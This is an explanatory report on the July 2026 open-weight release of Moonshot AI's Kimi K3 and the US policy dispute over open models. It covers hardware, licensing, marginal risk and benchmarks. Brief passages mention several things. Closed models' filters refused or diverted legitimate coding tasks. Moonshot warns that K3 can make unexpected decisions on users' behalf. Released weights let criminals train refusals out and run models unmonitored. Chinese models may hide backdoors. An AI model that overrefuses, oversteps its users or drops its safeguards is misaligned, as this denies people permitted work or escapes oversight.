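# Kimi K3 and the 2026 debate over the dangers of open-source AI

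## Kimi K3 and what releasing a model's weights means

Kimi K3 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and at first offered it only through its own apps and paid service. On 27 July it published the model's weights, which let anyone with enough hardware download, run and alter K3 without Moonshot's involvement. K3 came close to the best American models on common benchmarks, and the news reached the front page of the New York Times, as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* noted on the day of the release. The debate over whether companies should publish such models at all, which had mostly occupied specialists, became public.

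A language model consists of a long list of numbers and a much shorter program that combines them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model predicts text well. These numbers, called weights or parameters, stay fixed once training ends. To run the model, which engineers call inference, a computer splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the weights to compute the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Nearly everything the developer paid for is in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them has the model.

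### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send text in and get text back. Moonshot AI conceded in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 was still behind two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code that produced them.

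"Open source" is a stricter term, borrowed from software, where it means that anyone may read, change and share a program's source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, has also written one for AI. Version 1.0 says that anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, developers must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, but they must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how they filtered it.

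K3 falls well short of that. Its entry in the chip maker Nvidia's online catalogue lists the size, collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed (NVIDIA, 2026). Moonshot did publish more than the weights. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), the company also released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code, such as tools for running AI agents at scale and a library for communication between chips. This helps people run K3 efficiently, but it would not let them rebuild the model.

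The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" and never calling the K3 licence open source. Others in the debate have used the terms more loosely. Tom Bedor explains in a footnote to *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*, the post that gave the dispute much of its shape, that by "open source model" he means an open-weights model, and many of the people he argues with use the phrase the same way. The distinction doesn't matter for most of the alleged harms, which would follow from the weights alone. It does matter when someone argues that open models are safer because anyone can inspect them, since people inspecting K3 have its weights but not its training data.

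### The model

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The largest earlier Chinese models had 1.6 trillion, Shepparton News reported, and Moonshot's K2, released in July 2025, had one trillion. K3 accepts images as well as text. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, is about a million tokens, enough for several long novels.

Kimi K3 uses only a small part of the model for each token. A language model is a stack of layers, and in an ordinary "dense" model every weight in every layer helps produce every token. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes as having a large pool of separate blocks in each layer, only a few of which run at a time. K3 has 93 layers, only one of them dense. Each of the other 92 contains 896 of these blocks, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts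 in each of these layers run every time. Despite the name, the experts are not specialists in subjects like law or chemistry. The router learns its own way of dividing the work during training, and the divisions seldom match any subject a person would name.

Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3*, a technical summary published with the weights, lists 104 billion active parameters per token, a little under 4% of the total. Each token therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would in a dense model with 104 billion parameters. But the next token may use a different 16 experts in every layer, so a computer has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters in quickly accessible memory to answer at a useful speed. The cost of that much memory largely determines who can run K3.

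### Who can run it

Developers have commonly stored each weight as a 16-bit number. At that precision K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot spent the later stages of training getting the model used to coarser 4-bit weights, which cuts the figure to a quarter:

2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes. The difference arises because only the experts use the 4-bit format; the rest of the model stays at 16 bits, according to the deployment recipe in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*. Going by the dimensions on the model card, each routed expert has about 33 million weights, so 896 experts in each of 92 layers have about 2.72 trillion weights in total. The 4-bit format adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, so the experts take up about 1.45 terabytes. Roughly 55 billion other weights, at two bytes each, account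 for the remaining 0.11 terabytes.

Models of this kind run on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, most of them Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). A server usually has eight. If each has 192 gigabytes of memory, the total is 1,536 gigabytes, slightly too little to hold the weights, so at least nine chips are needed. Running the model takes more memory, because the chips must also store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the team behind vLLM, a free program for serving models, gives a minimum of 16 chips for Nvidia's B200, which has about that much memory. The model "can barely fit" on a single machine with eight of the newer B300s, which have more memory. Eight of AMD's MI355X chips are also enough. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, but that advice is for companies serving many customers efficiently, and a single team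 can manage with far fewer.

Users can also rent the machines instead of buying them. The day after the release, Hyperstack (2026), a company that rents out GPUs, ran K3 with its full million-token context on 32 older H100 chips, at $64 an hour. Runpod, a competitor, suggests one rented eight-chip B300 machine for testing and light internal use. Both companies have a commercial interest in making the job look easy, though Hyperstack's account is specific and describes an actual run. At its price, a year of continuous use would cost about $560,000, which a mid-sized company, a university or a government agency could afford. An afternoon would cost a few hundred dollars. Running K3 privately for a short time is therefore limited less by money than by technical skill, which matters when either side of the debate says that "anyone" can run it or that it takes "a data centre".

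Home computers are close to useless for running K3, at least for now. In March 2026 hobbyists ran the one-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on laptops by reading experts from the disk as each token needed them (Willison, 2026, *13 posts tagged "kimi"*). One of them reached about 1.7 tokens a second, or roughly a word a second. K3 activates more than three times as many weights per token, so the same method would presumably be even slower.

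Most people who use K3 will run it on another company's computers. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* cited a Reuters report that few users were likely to deploy such a large model themselves. Instead, hosting companies download the weights and sell access by the token. On the day of the release, OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, listed seven providers of K3, most of them charging the same as Moonshot. Nvidia added a trial version in August. Moonshot needed the extra capacity, because demand had exceeded its own within 48 hours of the July announcement and it had stopped accepting new subscribers.

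Companies that host an open-weight model have some control over how their customers use it. They can log and filter requests and ban customers, much as OpenAI can, and they can set their own rules. Databricks, a large American data company, forbids customers to use the Kimi models it hosts to build competing AI systems, for example. But no single company controls access to an open-weight model, as one does with a closed model. A customer banned by one host can try another, or rent chips and run the model without a host.

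### The licence

Publishing weights costs a developer sales, since other companies can then sell the same model, but Moonshot had learned that keeping them private could be worse. According to Interconnected, the company's first Kimi model was closed and did so poorly that Moonshot released the weights of later generations, which won it a following among programmers abroad. The K3 licence is an attempt to keep that following and recover some of the lost revenue.

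Moonshot AI's licence for the weights lets anyone, free of charge, use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the model, and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on new data to change its behaviour. The main restriction applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, which gives outsiders access to a model with real control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", and practically every cloud provider, including Amazon, exceeds it. The rule exempts products that only build K3 into a particular feature and services that only relay requests to another host.

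A display clause carried over from K2 also requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to show the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a bank or ministry of any size can run K3 on its own machines without owing Moonshot anything, as long as neither the model nor its outputs reach third parties.

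The hosting clause alone would disqualify K3 as open source. The Open Source Initiative's first freedom is to use a system for any purpose without having to ask, and a host above the threshold has to ask; Moonshot can name a price or say no. Even under the most permissive licence K3 would still fail for want of information about its training data. (Nvidia's catalogue page describes the licence as "Modified MIT", after a well-known permissive software licence. That was Moonshot's label for the K2 terms, and the K3 licence has dropped it.)

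The licence has no list of forbidden uses and only requires users to obey applicable laws. That omission may matter more to the argument about danger, though a list would probably have changed little. Licences are enforced through the courts, which is enough to make Amazon negotiate but won't deter a criminal group that has downloaded a copy. As a side effect, the separate agreements create business dealings with a Chinese firm, which the US government could regulate more easily than downloads.

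### What the developer gives up and what users gain

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can look for signs of misuse, block an answer, close an account, or take the whole model offline. Moonshot encountered some of these controls when it ran rival models on an in-house set of 80 coding tasks, some of them about cybersecurity. Claude Fable 5 refused one task and diverted 13 to a fallback, and OpenAI's "cyber guard" intervened in 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks. None of these tasks was an attack, so the filters also interfered with legitimate work.

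Someone who runs K3 on their own machines has no such layer unless they build it. Nvidia states on its catalogue page that users are responsible for guardrails. K3 needs some even when its users mean no harm. Moonshot warns that the model can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, and it advises operators to write explicit limits into their instructions. Any refusals Moonshot trained into K3 are part of the released weights, but having the weights also makes it possible to train those refusals out.

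Release is also permanent. Until 27 July, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 by switching off its servers. After that, even if it deleted its page on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights, existing copies would still work. If testers discover next year that K3 is good at something dangerous, Moonshot will not be able to correct those copies.

An open-weight developer has to make all its decisions about a model before publishing it, and Moonshot seems to have drawn that conclusion. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to K3 of the same size. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This precaution can limit what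 the new model knows, but it does not affect K3, which anyone who prefers the older model's skills can still download.

The same facts also benefit users. A company can run K3 without its documents leaving the building, and Interconnected points out that some firms would never send sensitive data to a service controlled by a Chinese company. Because the release is permanent, no supplier can retire the model, raise its price or change its behaviour overnight. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user rather than being lent out under a company's rules. The same passage grants that they remove any possibility of gatekeeping, for criminals as well as everyone else.

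Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders adapt it. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 further. Outside work on K3 began before its release. Inferact trained a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check, which raised the speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370 in the vLLM team's tests. The helper uses K3's internal states, which customers of a closed service normally never see. This example is harmless, but it shows that outsiders can keep improving a released model after its developer has finished with it. A safety test from release day may therefore understate what people can do with the model a year later.

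### Marginal risk

The decision to release a model's weights is better judged by marginal risk, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. K3 can help a person write malicious code, but so can other models, search engines and other people, to differing degrees. Showing that a model could contribute to some harm is therefore weak evidence that releasing it was a mistake.

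Applying the test requires a baseline. Suppose K3 can find a certain kind of software flaw that earlier open-weight models miss but Claude Fable 5 also finds. If Anthropic's safeguards reliably stop attackers from using Fable 5 for this, K3's release gives them a new capability. If attackers can easily get around the safeguards, they already had the capability, and K3 adds convenience, secrecy and perhaps a lower price. The answer depends on how far K3 outperforms the best freely available alternative and how well the protections around closed models work in practice, both of which can be measured at least roughly.

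A weakness of the test is that its baseline moves with each release. People can already use K3, so K3.1 Pro looks like a small step by comparison, and the next model will look like a small step after that. A series of releases could each pass the test and together make a serious capability available to everyone. The test can also overstate a release's harm. If another laboratory would have published a similar model three months later, K3 only brought its harms forward by three months, and a fair estimate should count just that difference. How much this matters depends on how quickly open models follow closed ones and whether anyone can use the time in between to prepare.

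## The July 2026 dispute and Tom Bedor's post

Most of the argument over Kimi K3's weights took place between the model's announcement on 16 July and the weights' public release on 27 July. People were therefore arguing mostly about predictions, and for the first week they had no official tests of the model's dangers to rely on.

### From the announcement to the startups' appeal

In the week of the announcement, Chinese leader Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the country's AI industry would stay committed to open source and to spreading its models abroad. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, knew of no earlier public comment on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. The timing probably encouraged Americans to see a commercial release as a move by the Chinese state.

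Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who had just become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave the dispute its catchphrase on 17 July. In a post on X, he warned that the result would be "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate, and described that outcome as "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. He argued that free models would discourage the investment that pays for better ones. He and OpenAI said that the post was not company policy, and he later said he wasn't asking the government to discourage Chinese AI. Lambert, who describes Ball as personally supportive of open models, thought much of the backlash came from Ball's using the word "communism" without explanation.

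David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House from outside, drew a different lesson. On 19 July he wrote on X that the leading closed labs wanted the government to get rid of their open-source rivals. The next day the possibility of government action became public. According to Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), agencies had considered several measures against Chinese models in 2025, including trade restrictions on the labs, but officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked them all. Some of those officials had since left, and K3 gave supporters of the measures a reason to try again. One of Axios's anonymous sources expected slower pressure through procurement rules and publicity, not an outright ban.

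Technology companies had reason to take the reports seriously. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts that earlier that summer, a quarrel over a security flaw ended with the government using export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. A government willing to do that to an American company might well do more to a Chinese one.

The evidence that closed labs were lobbying for a ban is weaker than Sacks made it sound. A single source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had brought officials an idea for banning open-source models, but the source didn't name any labs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said he had not been part of any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, but he was speaking only for himself.

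Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were more openly warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly, but did not say how it would treat open ones. This falls short of asking for a ban, though such rules could easily burden open models more than closed ones.

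In the same week, apparently on 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, asking for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. It wrote on behalf of almost 200 companies, including the privacy company Proton and Y Combinator, which funds young startups. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* called the letter the first coordinated effort by the wider startup community to influence this debate. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quoted Suhail Doshi, who founded the startup Particle, predicting that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and send the survivors' money to Anthropic. Doshi had an obvious interest in saying so, and the association seems not to have said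 how many firms could not switch to another model. A White House official dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation".

By 24 July the administration had settled on a public position of supporting open-weight models while making accusations against Chinese companies, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Kratsios and other officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable by distillation, meaning it had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that the Commerce Department was also formally investigating Chinese firms' access to advanced American chips. Talks about restricting trade with Moonshot itself were still preliminary.

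On 23 July the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the two governments' testing bodies, released the first official test results for K3. They rated its hacking ability well below that of other frontier models. The results had little visible effect on the argument, which by then was largely about who would control the market.

### The open letter

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on 24 July as the first post on a new personal X account. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, shared it. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) named the two companies as leaders of the coalition behind the letter, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credited Microsoft with shepherding it. Microsoft also kept the list of signatories.

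The letter is about American leadership and never mentions China, Moonshot or K3. The signatories say that open weights give more organisations access to advanced AI, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition, partly because they think defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. They also defend ordinary distillation as a legitimate technique. They want the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Because the letter opposes only "premature" restrictions, a company could sign it and still favour restrictions later if evidence of serious harm appeared.

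The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the French model developer Mistral, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI initially abstained but signed over the weekend of 25–26 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 28 July, eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) put the total at more than 50 companies. Willison reported a total of 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270.

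The letter's wording stayed the same as the list of signatories grew. Later names in the August version of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) include Amazon, Intel, Spotify and Uber, along with many small firms whose products depend on open models. Two of these, Ollama and LM Studio, make software for running such models on one's own computer. The number of signatories shows that opposition to a ban was broad, but it is weaker evidence of how many would accept narrower rules, because signatories weren't asked about them.

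Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Critics, including Sacks, responded by accusing the company of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. He thought this danger existed whether or not the government published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also worried about criminals and terrorists misusing powerful models, and thought open-weight models could be riskier than closed ones in this respect because developers lose control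 of them. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to prevent such misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He agreed with much of the letter, including its points about access and customer control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he wanted tests before release to settle such questions. Instead of a ban, he proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models. His denial therefore did not resolve his disagreement with the signatories. If an open model failed a mandatory test, its developer would presumably have to change it or keep the weights private, which some of the companies on Huang's list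 might well call a restriction.

On 28 July, after the statement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, petitioned the US government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Amodei signed the petition. People at companies that had just signed Huang's letter were publicly sharing Anthropic's worry about the speed of progress, which suggests that the disagreement over open weights was narrower than Anthropic's isolation made it look.

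A day later Tom Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick with the opposite complaint, that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models, which might contain backdoors. Cotton proposed barring government contractors from using them. He also wanted the government to help build an American open-model industry, as did Huang's signatories.

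### Interests on each side

According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. The main participants fit this pattern reasonably well.

| Participants | What they feared or defended | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers (Nvidia, AMD, Intel) | Defended wide adoption of AI through models anyone can run | More demand for chips, whichever model customers choose |
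| Cloud and hosting companies (Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI) | Defended customers' freedom to choose and adapt models | Income from renting out computers and hosting open models |
| Startups (Little Tech Association) | Feared having to buy from OpenAI and Anthropic | Cheap models to build products on |
| OpenAI and Google | Defended open weights in general; OpenAI also wanted a national framework | Less competition if restrictions came; goodwill from developers if they signed |
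| Anthropic | Feared authoritarian governments with superior AI, and misuse of powerful models | Less competition from cheap models; a delay for Chinese rivals |
| US officials and Senator Cotton | Feared theft of American technology, dependence on China and backdoors | A larger American lead, and customers for American models |

The chip makers' interest is more complicated than the table shows. Nvidia sells so many chips to the companies training frontier models that a collapse in their income would hurt it, at least for a while. Bedor acknowledges this in a footnote but expects Nvidia to benefit in the long run, because people need chips to run free models too.

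Several of the big cloud companies would have done well under either outcome. Microsoft has a large investment in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have large ones in Anthropic, and all three rent out the computers on which customers run open models. They risked little by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence of how dangerous they think the models are. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, by contrast, exist to promote open software and don't depend on selling chips or hosting.

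In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) asked on 28 July whether the companies' support was genuine. OpenAI's support is the easiest to doubt, because it signed the letter days after warning policymakers about open weights, while preparing to sell shares to the public. But its earlier statement is compatible with the letter. OpenAI already offered an open model, and its spokesperson had said before the letter appeared that Chinese progress was no argument against openness. Signing looks more like an easy way to avoid Anthropic's position than a change of mind.

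Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American labs from competition, but argued that it would not address the threats he cared about. This is some evidence against Sacks's accusation, but it isn't conclusive, because controls on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that interests seemed to be driving the debate and hiding its real difficulties. Interests were certainly driving much of it, but a chip maker that defends open models or a closed lab that warns of the risks can be right even if it profits from its position.

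### Bedor's post

Tom Bedor wrote his post on his own blog, not as a spokesman for any of the companies. His résumé, which seems to date from 2024, lists seven years at Block, the payments company, where he led teams that built machine-learning systems, some for lending through its Cash App. He had also contributed to MemGPT, an open-source project that gives language models a longer memory. Block signed the open letter, but Bedor doesn't mention the company in his post, and it is unclear whether he still worked there in July 2026.

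Bedor published "The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad" on tombedor.dev on 23 July, the day before Huang released the letter. Programmers discussed it at length on Hacker News, a technology forum, where many objected to his use of "open source" for models like K3. It seems to have drawn little attention elsewhere. Press coverage of the dispute focused on Ball, Sacks, Huang and Amodei, and nobody seems to have published a substantial reply to Bedor. The post is worth examining because it collects in a few pages most of the arguments that defenders of open models were making separately.

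Bedor opens with Ball's remark about communism, then summarizes the closed labs' position as he sees it: they say open models are dangerous and un-American, and they want to be the gatekeepers who collect the tolls. Before answering any particular fear, he tries to reframe the subject, starting with ordinary software. Commercial programs are built on many layers of free code because companies save money by sharing the parts that don't distinguish their products and competing on the rest. Bedor suspects the labs dread language models becoming another shared layer, though he leaves open whether that will happen.

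He then compares open models to encryption, which the US government tried and failed to contain in the 1990s, and predicts the same result. He thinks singling out Chinese models wouldn't help, because nobody could say whether one fine-tuned by an American company was still Chinese.

Bedor then argues that companies outside China also have reasons to support publishing weights. Chip makers want more demand for computing. Startups such as Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released an open model, hope to sell services around it. Large business customers will want cheaper models they can adjust, and Google and Meta might support free models to undercut OpenAI's new advertising business. A day later, the open letter supported part of this argument, with Nvidia and Meta among its first signatories. But signing a letter costs far less than training a frontier model. Lambert judged Thinking Machines'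 model strong but not in K3's class, and Axios found powerful American alternatives "limited at best". Other companies may have the incentives Bedor describes but not yet have produced a model equal to K3.

Bedor thinks it makes no more sense to talk of an "AI race" than of an "Internet race." In his view, countries benefit by absorbing a new technology into their economies, and free models help them do it. This is a fair answer to someone worried about market share, but it doesn't address Amodei's fear of an authoritarian state with a decisive military advantage, where being first could matter a great deal.

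Bedor then briefly addresses what he calls bad arguments for fearing Chinese models. He rejects the charge that China is dumping cheap AI to destroy competitors, replying that software doesn't depend on a physical supply chain as steel and solar panels do. He says that anyone who dislikes a model's political slant can retrain it, and that public inspection is the best way to find a hidden backdoor. He ends by predicting that open-source AI will come whatever policymakers or business leaders want.

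The post begins with a complaint about journalists, business leaders and politicians who call open-source AI a dangerous threat. Bedor doesn't name any politician, though Cotton became an example six days later. He argues by name with Ball, the business professor and podcaster Scott Galloway, who made the dumping argument, and the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson appears only in a footnote, and by mistake. The quotations credited to him link to Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models*, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote. Ben Thompson wasn't raising an alarm about open models. He considered the frontier labs' advantage real, and he wanted the US government to accept Chinese competition even if that left OpenAI and Anthropic to fend for themselves.

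All three men were therefore arguing about business, specifically who will pay for frontier models, who can undercut whom, and who will keep their customers. This choice of opponents helps explain the largest gap in the post. Bedor never answers the argument that criminals could take a capable open model, train away its refusals, and run it on machines where nobody can monitor them or cut off their access. Axios had already reported Amodei's version of this argument the day before, and Bedor's own summary of the labs' case includes the claim that open models are dangerous.

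He comes closest in his paragraph on backdoors, where he says that responsible people patch vulnerabilities and attackers exploit them, so limiting responsible people's tools "only serves attackers". That is a strong objection to a rule that American companies would obey and criminals would ignore. It is a much weaker defence of publishing the weights, because a developer that keeps them private withholds them from attackers too. It also doesn't help much with biological weapons, where defenders can't issue a patch. Bedor could also answer that open models are unstoppable, as he predicts, but people would still need to know how much harm to prepare for.

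Other writers addressed the argument that Bedor left out, and not all of them concluded that governments should ban open models. A week after K3's announcement, a Semafor columnist wrote that users could remove the guardrails from open models and that the modified models could become valuable to hackers. The columnist thought Chinese models at the time could not yet do much damage, considered a ban impossible to enforce, and wanted governments to prepare for stronger models instead. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expected that criminals with open models might do billions of dollars in damage, but that governments would panic and ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He found bioterrorism more frightening, though he was somewhat reassured that most bioterrorists have been incompetent.

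## How close K3 came to the best closed models

K3 trailed the leading closed models on broad tests, though Lambert thought no open model had come so close since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Soon after Moonshot announced K3, an Axios headline read "China just erased America's AI lead", but it rested on a single leaderboard, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Kimi K3*. If the lead had been erased, governments and companies that had counted on some months' notice before a dangerous ability became freely available would have lost that notice.

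### Placings at release

Three early rankings drew the most attention. K3 came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, second on Vals AI's index, and first in Frontend Code Arena, according to Lambert.

The first of these is an average over varied tests. The version Artificial Analysis was using in early August combined nine, including office work, customer service for a bank, scientific programming and hard physics questions. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 was closer to the best closed model, Fable 5, which scored 60, than to the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, which scored 51.

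Vals AI concentrates on professional work, mainly in finance, law and programming. Frontend Code Arena has a narrower focus. Visitors ask for a web page, compare versions by two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings. K3's first place there means that voters liked its web pages best, which is a real achievement but doesn't mean that America has lost its lead. The Axios headline was based on this kind of result.

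K3 also did well on longer tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from thousands of input files, Artificial Analysis gave it an Elo rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Elo ratings come from chess. On the usual scale, the stronger side's expected share of wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the difference in ratings. A difference of 31 points means that Fable 5 would win about 54% of comparisons with K3, not far from a coin toss. On GDPval-AA, another test of office work, the difference was 92 points, or about 63%.

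### Where K3 fell short

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own test results supported this. By The Decoder's count, K3 finished first in about seven of the 35 tests Moonshot published and second or third in most of the others, while Fable 5 won the most. The comparison was somewhat inexact because Moonshot used three different agent programs (software that lets a model run commands and edit files) depending on the test.

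Critics also pointed to K3's hallucination rate, which rose to 51% from 39% for its predecessor K2.6. The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that allows models to decline to answer. Of the questions a model doesn't get right, the rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. K3 answered 46% of all questions correctly, up from 33%. Its wrong answers made up 51% of the remaining 54%, or about 28% of all questions, compared with 26% for K2.6. When K3 did answer, it was right about 63% of the time, up from 56%. K3 had broader factual knowledge than K2.6 but was less likely to decline when it lacked the correct answer. That is a weakness in a model that works unsupervised, but a smaller one than a 51% error rate would be.

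The evidence on token use is also mixed. Mowshowitz objected that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at K3's maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol need on similar tests. On AA-Briefcase, K3 averaged 120,000 output tokens a task, nearly three times as many as K2.6. Each task took 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5 took, partly because Moonshot's service was slow. Each task cost $10.57, more than Opus 4.8. Across the whole Intelligence Index, though, K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 and cost $0.94 a task, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis also ran Sol and Opus at their maximum settings, so Mowshowitz's objection applies more to Moonshot's launch results than to the independent ones.

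The published scores may understate the closed models' lead over K3. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Fable 5 and Sol were scored as deployed systems with fallbacks. When a safety filter hands a question to a weaker model, the answer counts towards the stronger model's score. Customers can't use any extra ability the underlying models have, though.

Other independent results in the first days were mixed. K3 came second in a debating contest between models and third on an extended set of word-grouping puzzles, where it cost more to run than Fable. On a test of legal work, it led by a wide margin in the share of tasks with every requirement met, but only by 94.6% to 93.6% in the share of individual requirements met. A small difference on individual requirements becomes larger when a task counts only if all of them are met. If a task had 20 independent requirements,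 models with those two rates would meet all of them 33% and 27% of the time.

Some early users thought such tests missed the main difference. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said people were drawing conclusions from nearly saturated benchmarks instead of trying K3 on very hard problems. In coding sessions, Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, found K3 about equal to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which would put it between three and a half and six and a half months behind. Ball had an interest in rating K3 low, but he also called it a very good model and said distillation couldn't explain away its performance.

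### Measuring a lead in months

A lead of three index points is hard to interpret, so analysts often convert it into time. They take an open-weight model's score and look back for the first closed model that scored at least as high. A programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts it as a subtraction:

lag = D − T,

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. GLM-5.2, for example, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. On the day of that comparison the best closed model, Fable 5, was already nine points above both. The lag is the age of the closed model that the open one has equalled, and the newest closed model can be a long way beyond that.

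The AI researcher Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3 lagged closed models by 95 days. K3's weights came out on 27 July, so the closed model it matched dates from 23 April. Measured to 16 July, when Moonshot began selling access to K3, the lag would be 84 days. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which applies item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so models that took different tests can be compared on one scale.

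The estimated lag depends on small score differences and on which closed models are counted. Closed models' scores jump with each major release, so an extra point or two can match an open model to a later closed one and shorten the lag by weeks. Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but restricted it to selected organisations, and Mowshowitz thought K3 was still solidly behind it more than three months later. None of these figures includes models that laboratories use privately.

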